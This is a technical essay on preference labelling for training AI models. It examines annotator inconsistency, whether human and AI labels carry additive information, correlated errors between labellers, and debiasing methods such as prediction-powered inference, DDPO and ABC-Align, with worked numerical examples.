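The evidence that wording matters comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and a careful reader might see a real difference within some of the pairs.

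Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and excluding these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the measure of inconsistency is questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme could appear inconsistent.

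Both datasets contain ratings of single items, which may be less stable than choices between two responses. A person whose scores drift could still choose the same response every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. For other cases, they propose four checks:

| What developers do | What inconsistent answers suggest |
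|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | No settled attitude |
| Reword an item without changing its meaning | A preference formed on the spot |
| Swap the order of the responses | Low effort, or a habit of favouring one position |
| Ask about the same value through different items | No coherent position on that value |

They estimate that repeating a small share of items adds 5–10% to the cost of labelling, and that adding reworded items brings this to 15–25%. A full retest after one or two weeks, with interviews and comparisons between groups, adds at least 50%.

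Developers would have to interpret the results of a repeat test carefully, because a weak preference produces low consistency. If someone prefers a response 75% of the time, two independent choices will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 20 repeated items per person, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a weak preference could easily look like no preference. High consistency can also mislead, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the test even if the developers meant "emotionally supportive".

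Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotation errors are systematic and that no statistical model can recover a preference that never existed. This is their answer to defenders of current practice, who can argue that random errors average out and that models can allow for unreliable annotators. They also say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which counts against the suggestion that annotators were simply careless. They concede that full testing is expensive and that nobody yet knows whether filtering labels this way improves a reward model. People's broad views may also be steadier than their scores for single responses, since most returning PRISM participants still endorsed their earlier statements about AI.

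Replacing people with a model does not solve the problem of non-attitudes, because developers usually validate AI labels by their agreement with human ones. If the human labels don't reflect real opinions, that agreement is not evidence that the AI labels are good. Public constitutions have the same weakness, since people may endorse an abstract principle they have never seriously considered, or respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

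How developers should treat inconsistent labels depends on whether annotators are providing evidence or exercising authority. If the labels are evidence of what people prefer, developers should discard any that reflect no preference. If the labels are votes, they count even when the voters made up their minds a minute earlier, and excluding inconsistent people could make the group less representative. Sensitivity to wording is a greater threat to the group's authority, because whoever writes the question may determine the answer. Developers could give each half of the group a different wording and, if the results conflict, return the question to the whole group for discussion.

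## Whether human and AI labels supply additive information

When developers treat human labels as evidence, the value of one more label depends on the labels they already have. Young conjectures that human and AI labels supply "approximately additive" information but gives no formula, and whether the conjecture holds depends heavily on the choice of formula.

### What additivity requires

Let T be the target judgement on a pair, A the AI label and H the human label. Each names one of the two responses. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If one response has probability p of being the better one, the uncertainty about T is

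u(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when both responses are equally likely to be better, 0.72 bits at p = 0.8, and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information I(T; A) is the average amount by which seeing A reduces the uncertainty about T. For two labels, the chain rule gives

I(T; A, H) = I(T; A) + I(T; H | A)

The last term is what the human label adds for someone who has already seen the AI label. The chain rule looks like Young's claim, but it holds for any two labels, including identical ones. Additivity also needs I(T; H | A) = I(T; H), so that the human label adds as much after the AI label as it would alone. Rearranging the terms shows when this happens:

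I(T; A, H) − I(T; A) − I(T; H) = I(A; H | T) − I(A; H)

I(A; H) measures how well one label predicts the other, and I(A; H | T) measures how well it does so once T is known, which depends only on how the labels' errors are related. The labels' information about T is additive when these two quantities are equal. If the errors are independent, I(A; H | T) is zero. But two labels that both beat chance still predict each other, because both correlate with T, so together they provide less information about T than the sum of what each provides alone.

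Researchers more often measure other properties of the two labels:

- **Agreement** is the share of pairs on which A and H match. It can come from shared mistakes as well as from correct choices.
- **Accuracy** is the share of pairs on which one label matches T.
- **Complementarity** means that a combined judgement is more accurate than the better source alone. Extra information makes this possible but does not guarantee it.

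### Two labels on the same pair

Suppose the AI label is right 80% of the time and the human label 70%, with independent errors, and each response is equally likely to be the better one. Alone, the AI label contains 1 − u(0.8) = 0.278 bits and the human label 0.119 bits. If the information were additive, they would contain 0.397 bits together.

The labels agree on 62% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the AI label is right 63% of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.62 × u(0.903) + 0.38 × u(0.632) = 0.645 bits, so the two labels together provide 0.355 bits of information. The human label adds 0.077 bits to the AI label, about two-thirds of what it provides alone.

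The extra information does not change the best decision, because the AI label is more likely to be right than wrong whether or not the person agrees. Developers who must pick one response should therefore follow the AI label every time, which leaves accuracy at 80%.

Having both labels helps developers judge which ones to trust. They can keep only the pairs on which the labels agree, or train on soft labels. Soft labels can reflect whether the person agreed with the AI, while hard labels copied from the AI can't. If the two labels' errors are independent, their log odds of being right add when they agree and subtract when they disagree. The AI label's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the human label's are 7 to 3, with natural logarithms of 1.39 and 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is therefore smallest when the reward model scores the AI label's choice 2.23 higher than the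 other response if the person agrees, and 0.54 higher if the person disagrees.

### Labels on different kinds of pair

Young would use the two sources mainly on different pairs. Suppose 95% of pairs depend on common distinctions, and the AI label is right on 90% of these. On the remaining 5%, the AI label is no better than chance, while people are right 75% of the time. AI labels alone are then 88% accurate overall. Sending the rare pairs to people raises overall accuracy only slightly, to 89.25%, but raises accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 75%.

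The information is additive here because the AI label contains no information about a rare pair, so the human label adds its full 0.189 bits. If people were also 75% accurate on common pairs, with independent errors, a human label there would add only 0.070 bits. Young's conjecture is therefore more plausible for labels that developers have routed well than for human and AI labels in general.

The result depends on the share of rare pairs, which Young assumed rather than measured. If that share were 20%, the same human accuracy would raise overall accuracy by 5 percentage points. The result also assumes that developers can recognise a rare pair. If they instead sent a random 5% of pairs to people who were 75% accurate on everything, overall accuracy would fall to 87.35%.

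In Young's linear model, human and AI labels together can provide more information about the target than the sum of what each provides alone. If AI labels reflected exactly the part of the target that the model's representations encode, and human labels reflected only the remainder, the two together would determine the target completely. But people judge whole responses, so their labels repeat much of what the model already encodes, which reduces the total information.

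### How the answer depends on the target

The accuracy figures in these examples are defined only once developers decide what T is. For an assistant tailored to one user, T may be that user's own choice. If H is the user's label, it equals T and provides the full 1 bit. The AI label from the first example would then add nothing, even though it provides 0.278 bits on its own. Adding the two figures would give 1.278 bits, which is more than the 1 bit available. AI labels are then useful only for pairs that the user has not labelled.

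If T is a panel's verdict, a panel member's label helps determine T as well as being evidence about it. Suppose five people vote, and each independently picks the more popular response 70% of the time. One member's vote matches the majority on about 75% of pairs, while an equally good judge outside the panel matches it on only 63%. A developer who compares a model with a panel member therefore gives the person an advantage unrelated to judgement. Once all five votes are known, the AI label again adds no information, because the votes determine T.

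Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, avoid this problem by comparing each human rater with the rounded average of the other raters. On essays by language learners, individual raters matched that average 51% of the time, while three language models matched the full panel's rating 14–30% of the time. On answers to general questions, the figures were 55% for the raters and 65–72% for the models. Whether a single person or a model better approximates a panel therefore depends on the task. However, the models' lead on the second task may not reflect good judgement, because a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%.

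When T is a group's considered verdict, the human and AI labels can also be wrong together. If both favour longer answers but the group, on reflection, does not, the labels will agree on many pairs where both are wrong.

### How much errors overlap

The table uses the first example again, with the AI label right 80% of the time and the human label 70%, and varies only how often both labels are wrong on the same pair. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent.

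| Correlation between errors | Both labels wrong | Information in both labels | Added by the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0% of pairs | 0.515 bits | 0.236 bits |
| 0 | 6% | 0.355 bits | 0.077 bits |
| 0.41 | 14% | 0.287 bits | 0.009 bits |
| 0.58 | 17% | 0.278 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0.312 bits | 0.034 bits |

The information in the two labels would add up only if their errors had a correlation of about −0.14, meaning that they coincided less often than chance. At a correlation of 0.58, the human label adds no information. In the last row, every AI error is also a human error, so the AI label is right whenever the two disagree, and the human label becomes slightly informative again. Developers can't exceed 80% accuracy in any row, because the more accurate label is always more likely to be right when the two disagree. To do better, they need information beyond the two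 choices, such as the kind of pair or a useful measure of confidence.

Several recent papers measure the overlap between human and AI errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reference answers. Topics included factual claims, unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive behaviour by models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four models detect synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors in forecasting 568 events.

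| Paper | Task | Person and model | Model and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Safety-related questions | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Synthetic evidence | 0.26–0.34 | 0.66–0.84 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | – | 0.77 on average |

In both papers that measured people and models together, human errors overlapped with a model's less than the models' errors overlapped with one another. A second opinion from a person should therefore usually add more than one from another model of similar accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the redundancy among models. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is approximately

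k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine AI judges in that paper had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Judges can also share a bias toward responses of a certain length or in a certain position in the prompt, two of the influences that *JABER* (2026) lists in its review of AI annotation.

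Even a model's most confident labels can contain errors that other models repeat. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. On a dataset of ratings of assistant replies, the language models agreed with one another about twice as closely as they agreed with the human labels. Some of that gap could come from noise in the human labels or from a rating convention that the models weren't given.

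Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. This would explain why people add more information than another model does, since random human errors would not correlate with a model's consistent ones. But the rule is only approximate, because annotators have biases too, such as the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers in Anthropic's early data. If a labelling model has learned the same bias, perhaps from similar text, its errors will correlate with theirs. The three papers in the table also used questions with a known answer or outcome, so their correlations may not carry over to preference pairs.

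### When a second source is sure to help

Developers rarely know how accurate AI labels are on a new kind of pair. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a decision maker can be certain that using an AI system's estimate will improve on the human one.

In their model, a person and an AI system each give a numerical estimate of the target with some error. The decision maker can see how the two estimates relate to each other, but does not know exactly how closely the AI estimate follows the target. With that knowledge, they would benefit whenever the AI estimate contained anything new. Without it, they are sure to benefit if the AI estimate follows the target by at least some known minimum and its errors have zero or negative correlation with the person's. If the correlation may be positive, a guaranteed improvement requires

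γ < δ · Var(H | T) / Var(H)

H and T are the numerical values of the human estimate and the target, γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI estimate and the target. The fraction is the share of the variation in the human estimate that the target does not explain. The decision maker can tolerate less shared error when the human estimate is better. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.25 when half of the variation in the human estimate is error, and below 0.05 when only a tenth is.

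This happens because the decision maker subtracts from the AI estimate the part that the human estimate already predicts, then moves the human estimate a little in the direction of what remains. When the errors in the two estimates overlap, the decision maker may subtract too much, and the remainder can point away from the target.

Byun and Wilder then measured how closely the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlate with human errors. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Forecasting errors can correlate without shared misjudgement, since two forecasters who answer 50% to every question make identical errors. The 0.216 figure may therefore be the better guide to shared misjudgement, though neither figure comes from preference labels.

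Instructions meant to make the AI system reason differently from people turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts. A prompt for contrarian reasoning did so on the social science experiments, moving the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The AI predictions became less accurate on their own, with mean squared error rising from 0.029 to 0.035. But combining them with the human predictions cut the error of the human predictions by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt, so a developer who chose labelling prompts only by the accuracy of the AI predictions alone would have rejected the more useful prompt.

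### From different errors to better decisions

Shi and colleagues show how large the gap between potential and actual gains can be. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of their questions, and Sonnet, the model, was right on 65.3%. The panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse held on 15.5%. A router that always picked a correct answer when either source had one would therefore score 78.0%.

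Their routers fell far short of this. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

Weak confidence signals are a likely cause. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68 and agreement within the human panel 0.64. Model uncertainty also predicts human disagreement poorly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two on a set of pairwise comparisons, and none for some attributes of assistant replies, such as verbosity.

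A small experiment in another field shows the same unused potential in combining human and AI judgments. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the joint judgment of two fine-tuned models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The models were right on 63% of the pitches, the expert majority was right on 42%, and at least one of these two judgments was right on 78%. Both were wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent. The paper describes the 78% as an upper bound that does not provide a usable rule for choosing between the models and the experts on each pitch.

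In at least one study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better for checking facts than either source alone. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which models scored below 70%, so their routers may have been tested under harder conditions. Preference pairs about contested or unfamiliar values probably resemble those conditions more than fact-checking does.

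Human labels can also add less information when annotators see AI output before choosing. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, the panels' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. If developers want human labels to add information, annotators should choose before they see the AI label.

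### The combining experiment by Lee and colleagues

Extra information in the labels matters only if it improves the trained model. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether mixing human and AI labels produces a better model. They trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 and used the largest to generate the AI labels, as in their main comparison of RLAIF with RLHF.

In the main experiments, larger labelling models agreed with human choices between summaries of Reddit posts more often. The largest model agreed on 78.0% of pairs, the next largest on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the largest. Lee and colleagues note that human annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in this dataset. This comparison probably favours the model, because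 they tested it only on pairs for which the annotator had expressed a strong preference.

Higher agreement did not consistently lead to better summaries. The system trained on labels from the smallest model beat the fine-tuned baseline in 68% of comparisons, not significantly below the 71% achieved with labels from the largest. Yet when two prompts for the large model produced labels with 76.1% and 78.0% agreement, evaluators preferred the system trained on the second set in 59% of comparisons. The reward model trained on that second set was less accurate on held-out human choices, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the first.

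Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness). The test favoured human labels because they came from the same source as the test choices. When evaluators compared the finished systems directly, they liked those trained with human labels and those trained with AI labels about equally on summaries and helpful dialogue.

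Lee and colleagues tested combining human and AI labels only on the summarisation task. They generated new responses with the baseline and the RLHF system, had the large model produce preference labels, and trained one reward model on the human-labelled and AI-labelled data together. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the first system, before and after statistically adjusting for summary length.

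| Comparison on summaries | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| *Main experiment* | | |
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| *Combining experiment* | | |
| Both kinds of label against baseline | 71% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 74% | 67% |
| Both kinds of label against human labels | 48% | 46% |

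Adding AI labels did not improve on human labels alone, and the 3-point difference in unadjusted win rates against the baseline was not statistically significant. The gap is 6 points after adjusting for length, but the figure for human labels against the baseline also differs by 6 points between the two experiments, so evaluation noise could explain much of the gap.

The result is evidence against expecting a clear benefit from adding AI labels to a large human dataset, but it does not show that the AI labels lacked new information. As in the first worked example, a second label can add information without changing which response is more likely to be better, and the reward model could not distinguish more reliable labels from less reliable ones. The human dataset also had about 92,000 comparisons, so there may have been little left to learn about ordinary summaries.

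The experiment also does not test Young's division. Summarisation is a familiar task, and Lee and colleagues pooled the labels rather than sending rare pairs to people. A benefit confined to 5% of pairs would hardly have changed the average win rate, so detecting it would have required a far larger or more targeted evaluation.

Lee and colleagues suggested two other designs. Developers could train on AI labels first and then collect human preferences on the improved system's responses, so that people judge only the remaining differences. They could also use many more AI labels than human ones, which has become more attractive as prices have diverged. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, while Lambert's textbook puts the 2026 figures at under $0.01 and at least $1. However, more AI labels would not remove a shared bias. Developers need to correct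 it using a human sample, a method that Liu and colleagues trace to work by Xia and others in 2026.

### Removing the human labels from a mixture

A more recent experiment removed the human labels instead. *SAIL* (2026) trains image-generating models over several rounds, mixing human preference pairs with pairs that the system generates and ranks itself. Without the human pairs, performance dropped sharply in the second round. Images from different random starting points began to look alike, while the reward scores rose above 90%. The reward model also became less accurate, so the next set of generated labels was worse.

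This is good evidence that human labels can add something when a system trains repeatedly on its own judgements. The labels also kept the reward model from drifting on ordinary images, so they can be useful without covering rare distinctions. Young's division would miss this benefit if it sent every common pair to the AI. However, *SAIL* studied images, and its self-generated labels came from the model being trained. An independent labelling model that stays fixed between rounds would not deteriorate in the same way, although the trained model could still learn to exploit the labelling model's biases.

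## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

In their combining experiment, Lee and colleagues put human and AI labels into one training set and weighted every label equally. When AI labels far outnumber human ones, pooling them this way barely reduces a consistent AI error. Suppose developers have 10,000 preference pairs and want to know how often people prefer a new assistant's response to an old one's. People label a random 400 pairs and choose the new assistant in 52% of them. A language model labels the other 9,600 and chooses the new assistant in 60%, partly because it favours longer answers. The pooled win rate is 59.7%, and adding more AI labels would bring it closer to 60%.

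Pooling has the same effect in training. Some pairs contain a warmer response and a more accurate one. If people choose the warmer response in 40% of these pairs, the AI chooses it in 70%, and people supply 4% of the labels, then 69% of the pooled labels favour the warmer response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is smallest when the reward model scores the warmer response 0.79 higher than the more accurate one. With human labels alone, it would score the warmer response 0.41 lower. Even if developers gave the human labels as much total weight as the AI labels, 55% of the weighted labels would still favour the wrong response.

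AI labels that usually agree with human labels can still give a biased average. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that with an agreement rate of r, the average can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, a win rate computed from AI labels can be 10 percentage points too high or too low.

### Subtracting the measured difference

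Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure how far the AI labels are off, then subtracts that amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the method its name in 2023. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that it is equivalent to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. It has three steps:

1. A model labels every pair, and people label a random sample of the same pairs.
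2. On that sample, developers subtract the human average from the AI average. The result is the measured bias.
3. They subtract the measured bias from the AI average on the remaining pairs.

Suppose the AI chose the new assistant in 61% of the 400 pairs that people also labelled. The measured bias is 9 points, and the corrected win rate is 60 − 9 = 51%. The same calculation can include a weight, λ, that controls how much the AI labels count:

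corrected win rate = H + λ(A_rest − A_sample)

H is the human average on the sample, and the other two terms are the AI averages on the remaining pairs and on the sample. With λ at 1, the corrected figure is 52 + (60 − 61) = 51%. The AI's preference for long answers raises both AI averages by about the same amount, so it cancels out. The 1-point difference suggests that the sample happened to favour the new assistant slightly, so the human figure is probably a little high too. For any λ fixed in advance, the corrected figure is right on average, however poor the AI labels are.

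How much noise the correction removes depends on how well the two labels match. In the simplest case, both labels choose each assistant half the time, they agree on a share p of pairs, and AI labels are unlimited. The variance of the corrected win rate, as a share of the variance with human labels alone, is then

1 − 2λ(2p − 1) + λ²

The best weight is λ = 2p − 1, which leaves 4p(1 − p). Plain subtraction, with λ = 1, leaves 4(1 − p).

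| Agreement, p | Best weight | Variance left with best weight | Variance left with plain subtraction | 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% | 160% | 104 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 84% | 120% | 119 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% | 80% | 156 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% | 40% | 278 |

With 400 human labels, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. The correction reduces it to 2 points when the AI and human labels agree 80% of the time, and to 1.5 points when they agree 90% of the time. Below 75% agreement, simply subtracting the measured bias is worse than ignoring the AI labels, because the measurement is so noisy.

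More generally, the best weight leaves 1 − c² of the variance, where c is the correlation between human and AI labels. Consistent errors can therefore be easier to correct than random ones. Suppose the AI always agrees when a person prefers the new assistant, but only 60% of the time when a person prefers the old one. Agreement is again 80% and the new assistant's win rate under AI labels is 20 points too high, but the correction leaves only 57% of the variance.

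The financial savings are moderate. At 80% agreement, about 660 human labels plus AI labels on 10,000 more pairs give the same precision as 1,000 human labels. If a human label costs $1 and an AI label $0.01, roughly the 2026 prices in Lambert's textbook, the total cost falls from $1,000 to about $770.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss. Their method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), trains the policy π by minimising

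L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The first sum runs over N pairs with AI labels. The second runs over n pairs with both human and AI labels, and estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss.

When the two labels agree, the bracketed term is zero. When they disagree, it simplifies to −d, where d is the policy's lead for the AI's choice, measured as in the DPO loss. Subtracting it adds wᵢd/n to the loss, so training reduces d. In ordinary DPO, the pressure on a pair fades once the policy orders it correctly, but the pressure from this added term stays constant. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising the few pairs on which the labels disagree. Xia and colleagues' theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards.

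The weight wᵢ corrects for the difference when the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs come from different models. If each response in a human-labelled pair is twice as likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs as under the model that wrote it, that pair counts four times. These weights can become extreme for long responses, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply.

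Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

(1/βε) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖ ]

- **√(v/N)** is the error from having a limited number of AI labels. It grows with v, a measure of how flexible the set of possible policies is.
- **√(vν/n)** is the error from having a limited number of human labels. It shrinks with ν, the rate at which human and AI labels disagree. If ν is 0.2, then 1,000 human labels make this term as small as 5,000 would if ν were 1.
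- **√ν · ‖ŵ − w‖** is the error from estimating the weights. It disappears if both sets of pairs came from the same source or if developers know the probabilities of the responses.

The factor in front includes β, the strength of the KL penalty, and ε, a lower limit on the weights and on the probability that the starting model assigns to any response. A particular 100-word response normally has a tiny probability, so 1/ε is enormous. Developers can use the bound to see which errors more labels would reduce, but not to decide how many human labels to buy.

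In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by reversing a random 40% of the true labels, then restored the true label on 20% of the pairs. For the task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a 125-million-parameter model wrote the pairs and GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels. The summarisation and dialogue tasks used existing human labels and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last row of the table comes from a further experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B supplied the AI labels and a larger Qwen3 model stood in for the human labellers. The rows use different opponents and evaluators, so only figures within a row are comparable.

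| Task | AI labels | Pooled labels | DDPO | All true labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | Weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

Randomly flipping labels does not test whether a method can correct a real judge's bias. If people choose one response 80% of the time, reversing 40% of the labels at random lowers its share to 56%, so it is still the preferred response. A real bias towards long answers can change which response is preferred. With the weaker model as judge, DDPO still beat pooling but closed less of the gap, although the pairs and the source of the "human" labels had also changed.

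Xia and colleagues also did not train a policy on the restored true labels alone, so it is unclear whether the AI labels helped. When AI labels are right only 60% of the time, plain subtraction makes a win rate 60% more variable than human labels alone would. The effect on training could be different, but only a comparison with a policy trained on the true labels alone would show it. Finally, the human-labelled pairs were a random sample of the AI-labelled set, so the weights should all equal 1, and the experiments did not test the weighting.

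The same paper also introduces debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), which does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. DIPO directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's. At each step, the policy generates new responses and an AI judge compares them. The human sample then corrects the judge's average, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. Errors in the weights do little harm if the judge is accurate, and errors in the judge do little harm if the weights are accurate, because the two errors appear in the bound only as a product.

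Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO eventually reaches the lowest possible variance if the judge's probabilities converge to the human ones. A judge with a lasting bias does not meet this condition. On the review task, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons, compared with 79.9% without the correction and 96.4% with all true labels. Sampled IPO, an existing method that trains on a fixed set of pairs and makes no correction, reached 86.8% and sometimes beat DIPO on summaries.

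### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Subtraction removes the AI's bias but passes on the noise of the small human sample. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. Their method changes how training computes each gradient, which is the set of slopes that determines how the model's parameters move at that step. It mixes three gradients:

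g = a · g_human + b · g_AI + (1 − a − b) · g_both

The first comes from a batch of human-labelled pairs. The second comes from a larger, separate batch of AI-labelled pairs, and the third comes from the human-labelled pairs with their labels replaced by AI labels. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 means training on AI labels alone. Setting a = 1 gives prediction-powered correction, with b as the weight λ.

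Let B be the size of the difference between the average AI-label gradient and the average human-label gradient. The mixture has a bias of (1 − a)B, because the two AI terms together have a weight of 1 − a. The choice of b affects only the noise. With n human-labelled pairs in the batch, unlimited AI labels and the best b, the expected squared error of a step is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

S is the variance of the human-label gradient that the AI-label gradient cannot predict. The error is smallest when

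a\* = B² / (B² + S/n)

and it then equals a\*S/n. Methods that allow no bias must keep a at 1, so their error can never fall below S/n, however many AI labels they use.

If S = 1, n = 100 and B² = 0.0025, then S/n is 0.01 and a\* is 0.2. The error is 0.002, one-fifth of the 0.01 floor. Training on AI labels alone would have an error of 0.0025, so in this case most of the improvement comes from trusting the AI labels. A larger bias shifts the weight towards the human labels:

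| B² | a\* | AI labels alone | Unbiased floor | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

Treating bias and noise as equally harmful makes sense for one step, but over thousands of steps on new pairs, the noise averages out while the bias keeps pushing in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias persists and describe a variant that gradually removes it.

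B is an average over all pairs, so it can also be small when the AI labels are badly wrong on rare ones. If the labels distort the gradient by 1 on 5% of pairs and not at all on the rest, B is 0.05 and B² is 0.0025, as in the first row. The best mixture then removes only a fifth of the distortion. Minimizing average error is therefore the wrong goal for developers who want human labels mainly to get rare distinctions right.

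Developers do not know B or S in advance, so the method has to estimate the right mixture during training. One technique is to split the human-labelled batch in half, measure the difference between the human-label and AI-label gradients in each half, and multiply the two differences. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average, while a real bias appears in both and remains in the product.

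### Results for ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of training. They compared it with human labels alone, with pooling, and with PP-SSL, an earlier prediction-powered method that fixes *a* at 1.

In the first test, the researchers trained a reward model on the Skywork preference dataset, changing only the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With human labels on 1% of pairs and random flips in 20% of the AI labels, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. The researchers call random flips an unbiased source because the errors are equally common in both directions. The flips still shrink the differences between rewards but rarely change which response should score higher.

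Another experiment is more informative about real bias because its AI labels came from weaker reward models. Frankel and colleagues report that the best of these models differed from the dataset labels mainly on style, such as length and formatting. Human labels covered 5% of pairs.

| Source of AI labels | Agreement with dataset labels | Human labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
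| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling became worse than human labels alone once agreement fell to 66%, while ABC-Align was the most accurate method in every row. In the last row, labels that agree with the truth only half the time still raised accuracy by 5 points, which is puzzling because they give the reward model almost no information about which response is better. Reducing the influence of a small human set may have limited overfitting. ABC-Align also did better with the second source than with the more accurate first one. The paper gives no margins of error, so small differences may be noise.

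The second test used DPO to train all parameters of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, with 10% of the AI labels flipped. With human labels on 5% of pairs, ABC-Align ordered 72% of held-out pairs correctly, against 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for human labels alone. Training on human labels alone reached only 68% when they covered 30% of pairs.

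The third test used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. With ABC-Align, the model solved 72.1% of school mathematics problems when 5% of prompts had trusted scores and 75.2% when 30% did. PP-SSL's results were 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

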